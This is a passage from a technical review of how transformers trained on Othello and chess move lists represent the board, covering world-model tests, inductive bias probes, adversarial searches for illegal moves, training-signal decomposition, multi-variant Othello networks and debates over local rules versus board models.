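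The test is harder for the championship model. Random detours take it into positions that good players would never reach, but the synthetic model learned from random games, so games with detours resemble its training data. The synthetic model's success therefore shows that it reliably handles positions like those it trained on. The championship model may fail because its legal play depends on the kind of game it learned from, or because it learned from far fewer games, and the test can't separate these causes.

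Li and colleagues had already reported a large gap between the two models in how often the top-ranked move was illegal and in probe error, so Vafa and colleagues understate the difference when they write that older measures rate the models about equally. The new tests do make the gap much clearer, and they show how it affects a whole game.

### What counts as accepting a move

The compression and distinction scores depend on the threshold ε, but the choice hardly matters for the synthetic model. Even with 30 legal moves, each should get over 3% of the probability, while all illegal moves together get around 0.13%, so a threshold of 1% falls well between the two.

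The championship model has no such gap. A legal move that strong players almost never choose may well get less than 1%, and the test then counts it as rejected. This can lower recall even if the network represents the board perfectly. A small change can also move a probability near 1% across the threshold, and the order of earlier moves may contain real information about who is playing and what they will do next. The network would then fail the compression test on two move orders that lead to the same board, even though it represents the board identically both times.

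Vafa and colleagues checked other thresholds for their main example, transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, but not for Othello. The next table gives their results for the transformer trained on random walks through the streets.

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
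| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a very low threshold, the network accepts nearly every move, so the compression test is easy to pass and the distinction test is impossible. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network's map is incoherent at every threshold. That seems right, but the failure looks severe at 0.1 and fairly mild at 0.0001. The detour test avoids this dependence on the threshold because it uses only the top-ranked move. It confirms that the championship model has a real problem with legality, but not that the problem is as complete as a score of 0.00 suggests.

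### Learning new facts about boards

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a trained network learns something new. They give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and continue training the network (*fine-tuning*) on a small sample of move lists and their labels. Suppose the sample includes "C5, C6, D6" with the label 1. A network that learns in terms of boards should then also answer 1 for "D6, C6, C5", although it has never seen a label for that list. Researchers call a learner's tendency to generalise in one way and not another its *inductive bias*, so the method is an inductive bias probe. (It has nothing to do with the probes that read squares from activations.)

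There is no right answer for boards outside the sample, so the method scores consistency over many tasks. Write *m*_D(*x*) for the answer that the network gives to list *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The two scores, before rescaling, are

R-IB = Pr[*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′)] for lists that lead to the same board,

D-IB = 1 − Pr[*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′)] for lists that lead to different boards.

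R-IB is high when the network makes similar predictions for games that reach the same board, and D-IB is high when it makes different predictions for games that reach different boards. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Their transformer, which has 12 layers and is larger than Othello-GPT, ranks a legal move first 99.9% of the time. They fine-tuned each network separately on 100 tasks of 100 examples each, and did the same with untrained copies.

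| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello made the four recurrent architectures more consistent about identical boards but did not improve the transformer's consistency. It made all five architectures worse at distinguishing different boards.

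The networks seem to group boards partly by their legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards and found that the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the rest. D-IB was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in every other network. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the outputs were often partly wrong but often had the same legal moves as the true board. Such a network might treat the positions after C5 and D6 as the same, for example. However, boards with the same legal moves are probably similar in other ways too, and the D-IB comparison doesn't control for that.

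Vafa and colleagues take these results as a sign that the networks rely on heuristics and not on the board. I think the results need more support before they can show how a network chooses its Othello moves, because of three features of the method.

A good representation of the board can itself lower D-IB. If a network stores each square along its own direction, two boards that differ in one disc have almost the same activations, and a few steps of fine-tuning will tend to give them the same label. D-IB treats these boards as no more alike than two boards with nothing in common. The result also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Going from 10 examples to 500 raised the transformer's D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853 and lowered its R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578.

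The networks also failed to use information that they almost certainly have. Discs never leave an Othello board, so two lists of moves can lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders, to stop networks from scoring well just by recognising sets of moves. But they also used the shorter lists at the start of each opening, and most pairs of those differ in which squares hold discs. A network could tell most of these boards apart by occupancy alone, which Othello-GPT represents almost perfectly after its first attention layer. A low D-IB is therefore better evidence of which features fine-tuning picks up than of which ones the network represents. The last layers mostly score the next move, so features of the legal moves are likely to be the easiest to pick up.

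In the same study, training on Othello helped a great deal when the new task had a simple connection to the board. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on three such tasks.

| Task | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

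Across the five designs, the inductive bias scores correlated with results on these tasks, so the scores measure something relevant to transfer. But a network can compute the board and use it to choose moves without representing it in a form that fine-tuning on arbitrary labels will use.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, a February 2026 chess study by Balogh and Jelasity, searches for a network's weak points, whereas detours only take it off the path it would choose. A network is *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample therefore disproves soundness, and no probability threshold is needed.

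Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on lists of chess moves in start-and-end notation. Three of their datasets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contain purposeful ones (500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the engine Stockfish and 16 million human games from Lichess). For each dataset, they trained one network the usual way, to predict the next token, and another to predict an equal probability for every legal option. They then trained a second version of each network together with a linear probe for the board, which rewarded the network for keeping the board readable.

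In each test game, the adversary plays white and the network plays black. The adversary makes only legal moves, and it wins if the network's reply is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing white's move:

- *illegal-move search* picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply
- *probe-error search* picks the move after which the board probe is most wrong
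- *least likely* picks the legal move that the network itself considers least probable, as in adversarial detours
- *random* picks any legal move
- *most likely* picks the legal move that the network considers most probable

They started from 1,000 different ten-move openings from each network's training data. The table gives the adversary's success rate in percent against networks trained only to predict the next token. Three of the Lichess figures are approximate because they come from reported differences.

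| Training games | Illegal-move search | Probe-error search | Least likely | Random | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 99.6 | 88.6 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 41.9 |
| 2 million random | 99.9 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 40.8 |
| 10 million random | 97.2 | 54.1 | 51.6 | 67.3 | 17.2 |
| 16 million Lichess | about 39 | about 6 | about 7 | 10.7 | 28.7 |

In ordinary test games, 99.86% of the moves made by the network trained on 10 million random games were legal. The search still beat this network almost every time, and did nearly as well or better against most of the other 23. None of the 24 networks was sound.

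The low success rates against the Lichess network seem to contradict the Othello results, where the model trained on random games was the reliable one. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network did well only because its moves lead back to familiar positions, so they tested it from random openings. The search then succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The championship Othello model failed in a similar way after detours.

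The near-100% figures are less dramatic than they look for two reasons. First, the adversary also wins if the network wrongly predicts that the game has ended. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the search forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. A false ending is a mistake about the rules, but it may mean only that the network can't reliably detect checkmate or stalemate. The game stops there, so the adversary might have forced an illegal move later. Second, the training games had at most 150 moves, and many networks broke down abruptly once a test game went past that. This especially affects the networks trained to predict all legal options, which usually lasted longer. With 10 million random games, they lasted an average of 81 moves against the search, compared with 52 for next-token training. Failures beyond move 150 show that a network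 depends on the length of the move list, which a pure board representation would not, but they are poor evidence about ordinary positions.

### The probed board in the chess study

Training with a board probe had almost no effect on soundness. With 10 million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% of squares to practically 100%, yet the search succeeded in 97.6% of games instead of 97.2%. Searching for positions where the probe is wrong was also a weak attack. It did make the probe much less accurate, but its overall success rate was below that of random play against all 12 networks trained on random games. It did force more actual illegal moves than random play against 11 of the 12. (The published split into illegal moves and false endings accounts for only part of random play's successes.)

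Balogh and Jelasity also examined the illegal moves that the probe-error search had produced. If a network follows the board the probe decodes, its illegal moves should be legal on that board. Only 14.4% of them were legal there for the network trained on 10 million random games, and 5.1% for the version trained with the probe. The gradients of the probe and of the next-token output were also nearly perpendicular, so the two depend on different directions in the activations. The researchers conclude that in most of their networks, the extracted board has no causal role in choosing the next token.

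These tests, however, read the board from the last layer, where we would least expect it to affect the move. Karvonen found that deleting a piece from a chess network's board representation worked well in the middle layers but barely changed the network's moves at the last layer. By then, the network has presumably already used the board, and the probe may be finding what is left over. The gradients were nearly perpendicular, but any two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions would be too. The conclusion therefore holds for the last-layer board, but the tests do not show whether an earlier representation guides the choice of move.

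The types of error fit this more limited reading. The researchers note that only two kinds clearly come from a wrong board: moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The illegal-move search more often produced other kinds, such as moving a piece that can't legally move at the time or moving one in the wrong direction. These could equally come from a wrong board or from an accurate board and faulty rules.

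### What each test would catch

A network could always represent the board correctly but have a gap in its legality rules, so that it overlooks captures of six discs in a row. Another could have no representation of the board and guess legal moves from cues such as which squares are occupied and which moves were played recently. Both would play mostly legal moves, but the tests would give different results for them.

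| Test | Accurate board, faulty rules | No board, useful cues |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Pass, because the same board always leads to the same mistakes | Fail if the cues depend on move order, otherwise pass |
| Distinction | Lower scores only where the missing rule matters | Lower scores wherever different boards produce the same cues |
| Detours | Fail if play happens to reach the gap | Fail where the cues stop working |
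| Inductive bias probe | Can pass, since the task doesn't involve legality | Should fail, but a network with a board can fail too |
| Adversarial search | Fail if the search finds the gap | Fail, probably sooner |

Compression comes closest to testing for a board separately from the rules, but it has to be combined with distinction. The Connect-4 model that gives every column the same probability passes compression perfectly and fails distinction completely. The adversarial search is the most sensitive to any fault, but it doesn't show whether the board or a rule is missing. To separate the two, researchers can compare a network that receives the board as input, like the transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which takes the whole position as text. If that transformer gives probability to illegal moves, the cause can't be a failure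 to track the board from a move list.

A third imaginary network would compute exactly the right legal moves from the move list without representing the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that always accepts exactly the legal next moves has recovered the game in their sense, so this network would get perfect scores for compression and distinction, and no adversary could make it fail. Only probes and edits could distinguish it from a network that does represent the board.

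For the synthetic Othello model, the edits make that third possibility unlikely, and its compression and distinction scores suggest that its moves depend on the position and hardly at all on the sequence that led to it. Its performance against a stronger adversary is the least certain part. The adversarial detours it handled used the least-likely strategy, which in chess had about the same overall success rate as random play, while the illegal-move search was far stronger. Since the model sometimes plays an illegal move even when it samples its own games, such a search would probably find many more. One could then check whether each illegal move would be legal on the board that a MINE/YOURS probe reads from the middle layers. If so, the model has lost track of the board; otherwise, the error more likely occurs when it uses the board to choose a move.

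## Why next-move training produces an uneven board representation

The training loss depends only on how well the network predicts moves. In many positions, some discs have no effect on which moves are legal, so a network could predict the next move perfectly without representing their colour. Othello-GPT still represents the colour of nearly all of these discs.

A disc that is irrelevant on one turn can affect whether a move is legal on the next. Suppose the corner H1 is white, F1 is empty and G1 holds a disc, and no other line through F1 or G1 makes a difference. On black's turn, the colour of the G1 disc doesn't affect which moves are legal. If the disc is white, black can't trap it, because H1 is also white and the row ends there. If it is black, there is nothing to trap. Black then plays elsewhere, leaving these squares unchanged. White can now play F1 only if G1 is black.

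In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn call a feature useless for next-token prediction if an optimal predictor does not need it. By this definition, the colour of G1 is useless on black's turn but useful on white's. They trace how training can produce both kinds of feature.

### Three routes for the training signal

The network predicts the next move at every position in a move list, and each prediction has its own loss. Training uses the gradient of the total loss to update the weights. Rofin et al. distinguish three ways this gradient can affect what a residual-stream vector represents, such as the vector after some layer on black's turn in the example.

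The *direct* signal comes from the prediction at the same position. It doesn't train the network to represent the colour of G1 on black's turn, because black's legal moves don't depend on that colour.

In *pre-caching*, training can improve the representation at one position because later predictions use it. For example, on white's turn, attention can copy the owner of G1 from the previous position, so an error in the earlier representation can increase the loss on white's move.

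*Circuit sharing* arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. The colour of G1 does affect the next move in many other positions, so training produces weights that compute it, and the model also uses those weights here, on black's turn.

For position *i* and layer *k*, let *Lⱼ* be the loss at position *j*. Let *Lⱼ*ˢᵍ be the same loss with a *stop-gradient* on the chosen vector, which leaves the prediction unchanged but prevents the gradient from passing back through that vector. The three parts are

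direct = ∇*Lᵢ* − ∇*Lᵢ*ˢᵍ

pre-cached = Σ (∇*Lⱼ* − ∇*Lⱼ*ˢᵍ), summed over later positions *j* > *i*

shared = Σ ∇*Lⱼ*ˢᵍ, summed over all positions *j*.

The stop-gradient terms cancel in the sum and leave the ordinary gradient, so the decomposition is exact. But the shared part is a remainder that includes every gradient path that bypasses the chosen vector. For example, gradient from the loss on black's next move can also reach the weights through attention to earlier positions. A large shared part therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the feature at some other point in the game.

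If a feature never helps predict the immediate next move, training can favor computing it only through pre-caching, in which a network computes information at one position for use at later ones. This may help explain why Othello-GPT records which discs have just flipped, since that information seems to be useful mainly to attention heads at later positions.

### Training without one of the routes

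*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced *myopic training*, which removes pre-caching by letting attention read earlier positions as usual but stopping the gradient from flowing back to them. Rofin and colleagues remove sharing with *untied training*, which uses one set of weights before a chosen position and another after it.

They first tried both on two artificial tasks, using two-layer transformers and ten random seeds. In the harder task, the network receives ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then must output the token that most often followed an A. In one solution, the first layer marks each token that follows an A, and the second layer collects the marked tokens. The marks are useless during the ten random tokens, where there is nothing to predict.

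The first output was right 99% of the time with ordinary training, 100% with untied training, and only 76% with either kind of myopic training. In the easier task, which only requires the most frequent token so far, every version succeeded at least 96% of the time. In both tasks, probes recovered the useless feature least reliably when both routes were off, and restoring either route made recovery more reliable.

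For Othello, the researchers switched off only pre-caching. The resulting myopic network trained less stably and performed worse than the ordinary one, and probes recovered much less of the board from it. This suggests that pre-caching matters in Othello, but it doesn't show that pre-caching is particularly important for useless discs, since a network that plays worse may represent every disc less accurately.

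### Useful and useless discs in Othello

Rofin and colleagues classed a disc as useful if flipping it changed the set of legal moves, and as useless if it didn't. They trained a six-layer network with vectors of 256 numbers on 5.12 million random games, using each game once. Unlike the original Othello-GPT, the network received a token whenever a player passed. Linear probes recovered useful discs better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

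They then estimated how much each route had contributed. A probe of the finished network gives a direction **w** for each square. At any point in training, the mismatch between the current and finished versions of that feature is

*R* = ½(**w**·**r** − **w**·**r**\*)²,

where **r** is the current residual stream and **r**\* the final one. The researchers trained the network again from the same starting weights, with the games in the same order, and calculated how much each part of every training step reduced *R*. The total over the whole run is that part's *influence*. It is positive if the part moved the feature towards its final form.

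The next table gives their 95% confidence intervals. To limit the computation, they used only the 16 central squares and every fourth move from 4 to 56.

| Training signal | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

At the midpoints of the intervals, the combined influence is about 15.6 for useful discs and 7.2 for useless ones, a gap of 8.4. This gap comes from the direct signal, which differs by 8.6, while the differences in sharing and pre-caching nearly cancel. For useless discs, sharing contributes about 6.4 and pre-caching about 1.8, so the network seems to represent these discs mainly because it uses the same weights at every position.

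The pre-cached influence on useful discs is indistinguishable from zero, which is harder to explain because later positions should also benefit from a correct record of a disc that matters now. The researchers also found that the direct signal seemed to become less important relative to pre-caching as the game went on, but they describe these results as noisy. All the estimates come from a single training run, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary between random seeds.

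The useless group also mixes discs that will matter on the next turn, like G1, with discs that can never matter again because their row, column and diagonals are already full. Pre-caching would explain why the network represents the first kind, but not why it represents the second, so comparing them would test the account more directly.

As in the latent saliency maps, some discs seem irrelevant only because a move is also legal along a second line. This probably makes the measured gap smaller. But many useless discs lie deep inside filled regions and may have flipped many times, which makes their colour harder to compute. The researchers don't match the two groups for this difficulty, so part of the probe gap may come from it rather than from a missing direct signal.

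### How much of the fragility this explains

Vafa and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, and Rofin and colleagues offer their results as an explanation. The explanation is plausible because the direct signal favours exactly the discs that affect legal moves. It best fits the networks whose whole-board outputs were partly wrong but often had the right legal moves.

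But this explanation combines two measurements made on different networks. Rofin and colleagues didn't fine-tune their network on arbitrary labels, so they can't show that the discs it represents poorly are the ones it would ignore in that test. The gap in accuracy between useful and useless discs may also be small in a well-trained network. In the original synthetic model, a linear probe gets 99.6% of squares right. Even if every error fell on useless discs, and these made up only a quarter of all squares, the probe would still get 98.4% of the useless discs right. An inaccurate board would therefore be an unlikely reason for such a network to do badly in a fine-tuning test.

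The uneven signal also doesn't directly explain illegal moves. If the network gets the colour of G1 wrong on black's turn, black's legal moves are the same either way. The error can cause an illegal prediction only if it carries over to a later turn, but the network largely recomputes the board at each position.

In their chess experiments, Balogh and Jelasity trained a network together with a board probe, which directly trains the network to represent every square, whether or not it matters for the next move. In the adversarial tests, this hardly reduced forced errors, which suggests that a more complete board representation is not enough to prevent illegal moves. The evidence is limited because the probe used only the last layer.

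### Several rule sets in one network

Changing the rules of the training games is another way to study the effect of training. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained eight-layer networks on equal numbers of games from two variants of Othello. The networks received no label for the variant, so they had to infer the rules from the moves.

One study compared ordinary Othello with three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of an outflanked run, so it differs from ordinary Othello only when the run has at least three discs. In DelFlank, which has a different starting position, a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs, and outflanked discs disappear from the board. Iago keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares.

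For each pair, the researchers trained one board probe per variant on the same mixed network and measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions. They then looked for the rotation of the whole space that best aligned one set of directions with the other. The rotation can be chosen so freely that even random directions reach a similarity of about 0.68 once aligned.

| Variant compared with ordinary Othello | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
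|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | up to about 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

The high similarity for NoMidFlip is unsurprising, since the two games usually produce the same contents for a square. DelFlank is more informative because it has a different rule for legal moves. Directions from the ordinary Othello probe can also edit a DelFlank board, so the board representation seems to be shared across the two legality rules.

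Iago and ordinary Othello share structure in a different way. Chawla and colleagues rotated activations from ordinary games at a single layer, and the network then correctly predicted the corresponding Iago moves. The same rotation worked at every layer but the last, so the two representations have the same structure. But their similarity was near zero before rotation, which suggests that they use different directions for the same square. A neuron that detects a disc on D5 in one game would therefore probably be of little use in the other. The network may have learned the same structure separately for each game.

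### Where the rules diverge

Ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip have the same legality rule, and many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For these lists, the network has to account for both boards, weighted by how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues traced how it does this. The layer numbers below start from 0, whereas theirs start from 1.

Up to layer 3, a probe for which game is being played does no better than one trained on the move list alone. From layer 4 on, it is about 90% accurate. The signal comes mainly from the MLP in layer 3, which responds strongly to squares where the two games differ and hardly at all to the others. One attention head in layer 4 then passes the signal on in a form later layers can use. Ablating that head reduced the signal by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in the layer.

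To test whether this circuit controls the choice of rules, the researchers changed its activations on move lists still legal in both games. They measured what share of the probability on moves legal in only one game went to ordinary Othello moves. The share was 0.48 without a change, 0.68 when they pushed the circuit towards ordinary Othello, and 0.01 when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip. Pushing the runner-up head had no effect.

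A related edit at layer 4 made NoMidFlip moves more likely but barely changed how well a probe could read the NoMidFlip board. The two games differ only in their boards, so the new moves must depend on information about the NoMidFlip board that was present before the edit. Probably the network represents both possible contents of a disputed square, and the circuit influences which one later layers use.

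Besides switching between the two rule sets, some of the circuit's components probably also compute something that both rule sets need. Ablating the circuit raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115, while the total probability of valid moves fell from 0.999 to 0.964. If both figures come from the same positions, most of the lost probability went to moves that are illegal in both games.

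The network handles DelFlank differently, which reflects how rarely training rewards tracking a second board. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19,500 should still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On longer move lists that are legal in both games, the DelFlank probe is only about 67% accurate in layer 4, compared with about 99% for the ordinary Othello probe.

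Here the network seems to choose one set of rules early. Steering it towards DelFlank in layer 1 or 2 made DelFlank moves much more likely, but steering in layer 4 had almost no effect. Steering in layer 1 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe in layer 4 from 67.1% to 77.4%, so it changed the board that the network computed as well as the moves it predicted.

These experiments show that the network can use the same board format for different rule sets and a small circuit to handle conflicts. They reveal less about how it computes flips, because two sets of local rules could produce results in the same format, and so could one general procedure with a few exceptions.

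### Random and expert games

In a random game, a disc affects the next move only by affecting which moves are legal. A strong player may also consider discs that have no effect on legality, so more discs can help predict the next move in an expert game. On Rofin and colleagues' account, training on enough expert games should therefore produce a more even board representation. Li and colleagues' saliency maps offer some support for this, since the championship model's predictions depended on many more squares than those of the model trained on random games.

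The championship model represents the board less accurately overall than the synthetic model, perhaps only because it trained on roughly 1/180 as many games. With two-layer probes, its error falls from 12.8% after layer 0 to 9.4% after layer 3, then rises to 12.4% after layer 7, while the synthetic model's error keeps falling until layer 6. The championship model's later layers may replace some board information with features for choosing good moves, or the model may just have learned a less stable board representation from too little data.

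Balogh and Jelasity make a fairer comparison in chess, training one network on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 high-quality games. An adversary playing random legal moves forced an error in 95.4% of games against the first network and 82.3% against the second. When the adversary instead played the moves to which each network assigned the highest probability, it forced an error in 41.9% of games against the first and 51.3% against the second. Neither kind of training data was clearly better at this dataset size.

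The amount of data had a more consistent effect. In ordinary test games, 94.65% to 96.71% of moves were legal for the networks trained on 500,000 games, compared with 99.75% to 99.98% for those trained on the largest sets. Training on human games can also produce an accurate board representation, as it did in Karvonen's chess networks. But nobody in these studies has measured whether expert games narrow the gap between discs that matter for legality and discs that don't.

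### Model size

Researchers have tested Othello networks with one to twelve layers and several architectures, including the seven that Yuan and Søgaard compared. These studies show that accurate move prediction doesn't depend on one particular design, but they don't isolate how network size affects the unevenness of the board representation. Rofin and colleagues used one small Othello network, and Chawla and colleagues and Balogh and Jelasity each used a single size. Karvonen's 16-layer chess network represented the board slightly more accurately than the 8-layer one, but this comparison covers overall accuracy, not unevenness.

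Model size might affect the routes differently. Wu and colleagues found that a transformer could learn pre-caching on artificial data. In ordinary language, especially with smaller models, their results better fitted the explanation that features useful for the current prediction also happen to help with later ones. Pre-caching became more important as the models grew. If the same is true in Othello, a larger network might represent currently useless discs better, but the direct training signal would still favour useful ones.

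A comparison would also have to control for the amount of training. Rofin and colleagues' network trained on each of its 5.12 million games once, while *MetaOthello*'s single-game networks made 250 passes through 20 million games, or nearly a thousand times as many games in total. The gap may shrink with more training, as the network learns to compute the harder discs. Measuring the gap repeatedly during training, in networks of several sizes, would show whether size, training time or both affect it.

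## Whether local rules and a board model are rivals

Researchers can read and edit a board in Othello-GPT's activations, and they have also found hundreds of neurons in the network that follow narrow rules. Whether these neurons are evidence against a world model depends partly on what a world model is, and there is no agreed definition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes three from the literature in a 2025 essay, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The loosest covers any "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world". Another requires representations that preserve the causal structure of the environment, but only as far as the agent's tasks need it. The strictest also requires them to be abstract and "algorithmically efficient", which Mitchell explains as not taking too much work to use.

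Under the second definition, a network may ignore discs that can no longer affect any move. Mitchell also mentions a more formal definition from reinforcement learning, in which a world model takes the current state and an action and computes a representation that helps predict the next state. Othello-GPT easily qualifies if the state can be the list of moves so far, but if the state is the board, it has nothing that clearly qualifies, because its limited depth prevents it from feeding each finished board into the next update. Neither answer depends on whether the network uses local rules.

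Mitchell also uses a scale from MIT professor Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a moving mechanical model, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

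### A board that the rules share

The researchers in the 2024 reverse-engineering project did not present their rules as an alternative to a board. They planned to rebuild the network by hand from such rules, and thought this would add evidence that the network uses a board as an intermediate step. On this reading, the network represents the board, and it uses the rules both to work out the board and to get from the board to legal moves.

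The best argument for this reading is that a network needs far fewer rules if they share a board. Suppose 20 different rules can set the owner of any disc. A neuron that detects the pattern "D6 is EMPTY, D5 is YOURS, D4 is MINE" can read the two owners from the board, whichever rules set them. Without a board, the network would have to link moves to legality directly, which could take 20 × 20 = 400 rules for this one pattern and 8,000 for a pattern with three discs.

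Othello-GPT's neurons seem to share a representation of the board. Neurons in early layers write to directions such as "C4 is YOURS", neurons in later layers read the same directions, and editing a direction changes the predicted moves. Rules that work together like this are more than a collection of correlations between moves, even if each rule is narrow.

The network doesn't seem to enforce that the contents of the 64 squares are consistent with each other, since edits to its internal board state work about as well for positions that no legal game can reach. It could still have a board model, because a wooden board can also hold an impossible position.

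### Mitchell's case against a bag of rules

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains that Li and colleagues' results did not impress her at first, because a two-layer probe might itself have computed the board. She reconsidered after the linear-probe result, which she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove. She now accepts that the board representation is causal and relevant to the task, but thinks no one has yet shown that it is also abstract and algorithmically efficient.

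Mitchell argues that if the 2024 project is right, Othello-GPT's representation is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. It would be mostly accurate, but hard to use for answering questions and too specific to adapt easily to a 10×10 board. She expects large collections of heuristics to be brittle in sufficiently novel situations.

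Mitchell's summary differs slightly from the 2024 findings, because the project reported that the network *computes* the board with local rules, whereas she writes that the *encoding* of the board is a collection of local rules. The encoding is simple enough for a linear probe to read, so later neurons can use it with very little further computation. The rules are in the computations before and after it. One of her two examples also has no exceptions: if B4 does not appear before A4 in the move list, then B4 is empty when A4 is played.

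The comparison with an orrery is also awkward. An orrery has gears for particular planets, and adding another planet would require new gears, so it would also fail a test like the 10×10 board. On Andreas's scale, only a simulator can answer questions about changed conditions.

Othello-GPT couldn't play on a 10×10 board even if it had learned a fully general procedure, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. A fairer test would add the missing tokens, continue training on the larger board, and compare how many games the network needs with how many a new network needs. If Othello-GPT's rules are tied to individual squares, its earlier training should help little with captures near the new edges.

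After detours, the championship model soon played illegal moves and the synthetic model mostly did not, so "brittle" describes the championship model better. Narrow rules may be brittle, but their narrowness alone does not make them so.

### Local checks in an exact method

The objection from compactness assumes that a network with a compact method would not look like a mass of local rules. A commenter on the 2024 report disputed this, citing a circuit that adds binary numbers.

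People add column by column and carry as they go. A parallel circuit can instead work out every carry at once. Write *gⱼ* for "both numbers have a 1 in column *j*", which generates a carry, and *pₖ* for "at least one number has a 1 in column *k*", which passes a carry on. Then

carry into column *i* = OR over all *j* < *i* of (*gⱼ* AND *pⱼ*₊₁ AND … AND *pᵢ*₋₁).

The rule for legal moves in Othello has the same form. For an empty square *s* and a direction *d*, write *s* + *kd* for the square *k* steps away. A move to *s* is legal along *d* if

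OR over all *k* ≥ 2 of (*s* + *d* is YOURS AND … AND *s* + (*k* − 1)*d* is YOURS AND *s* + *kd* is MINE).

Each bracket is one legal-move pattern, and writing out the formula for every playable square gives all 960. A perfect parallel method could therefore consist entirely of checks on one square and one line each, similar to the pattern neurons in Othello-GPT. The commenter adds that even an ordinary program with nested loops becomes a long series of local checks when it runs. Only the order of the checks distinguishes the program from a collection of local checks, and running them in parallel removes that order.

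Captures are possible in 304 combinations of a playable square and a direction. One neuron could in principle cover runs of every length for one combination, so 304 neurons would be enough for an exact method. The 2024 project's 610 near-perfect pattern neurons, which probably include some from the last layer, are only about twice as many, so this part of the network isn't obviously larger than it needs to be.

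Another commenter doubted whether rules that work anywhere on the board would be simpler for this kind of transformer, because the network would still have to apply each rule separately at every square within a single pass.

The reply is weaker for the first stage, where the network works out the board from the moves. Each bracket in the formula for legal moves is exact, but neuron L1N421 sometimes marks discs as YOURS when they are MINE. These mistakes alone don't rule out an exact method, which can also produce wrong intermediate results. Some adding circuits, for example, compute a block of columns twice, once assuming a carry arrives and once assuming it doesn't, and always keep the correct result. But nobody has traced what corrects L1N421's mistakes or shown that the correction never fails. The network's remaining errors would be better evidence of whether its method is exact than the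 number or narrowness of its rules.

### One description for all the rules

The commenter's reply also draws on circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of limited size and depth can compute. A fixed circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding longer numbers takes a different circuit. If the circuits for different sizes can be unrelated, a family of them can "solve" problems that no computer program can, because each circuit can have the answers built in. Theorists therefore often require a family to be *uniform*, meaning that one program can generate every circuit in it. The commenter suggests that, by analogy, Othello-GPT's rules might amount to a crisp algorithm if one short description generates them all.

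The analogy isn't exact, because Othello-GPT is a single circuit for a single board size, and any single circuit has some finite description. The relevant measure is how much shorter the description is than a list of the rules. The 960 patterns have a much shorter description, because the formula above generates them. The network's own neurons may not, since each covers a particular group of patterns and the grouping could vary from square to square.

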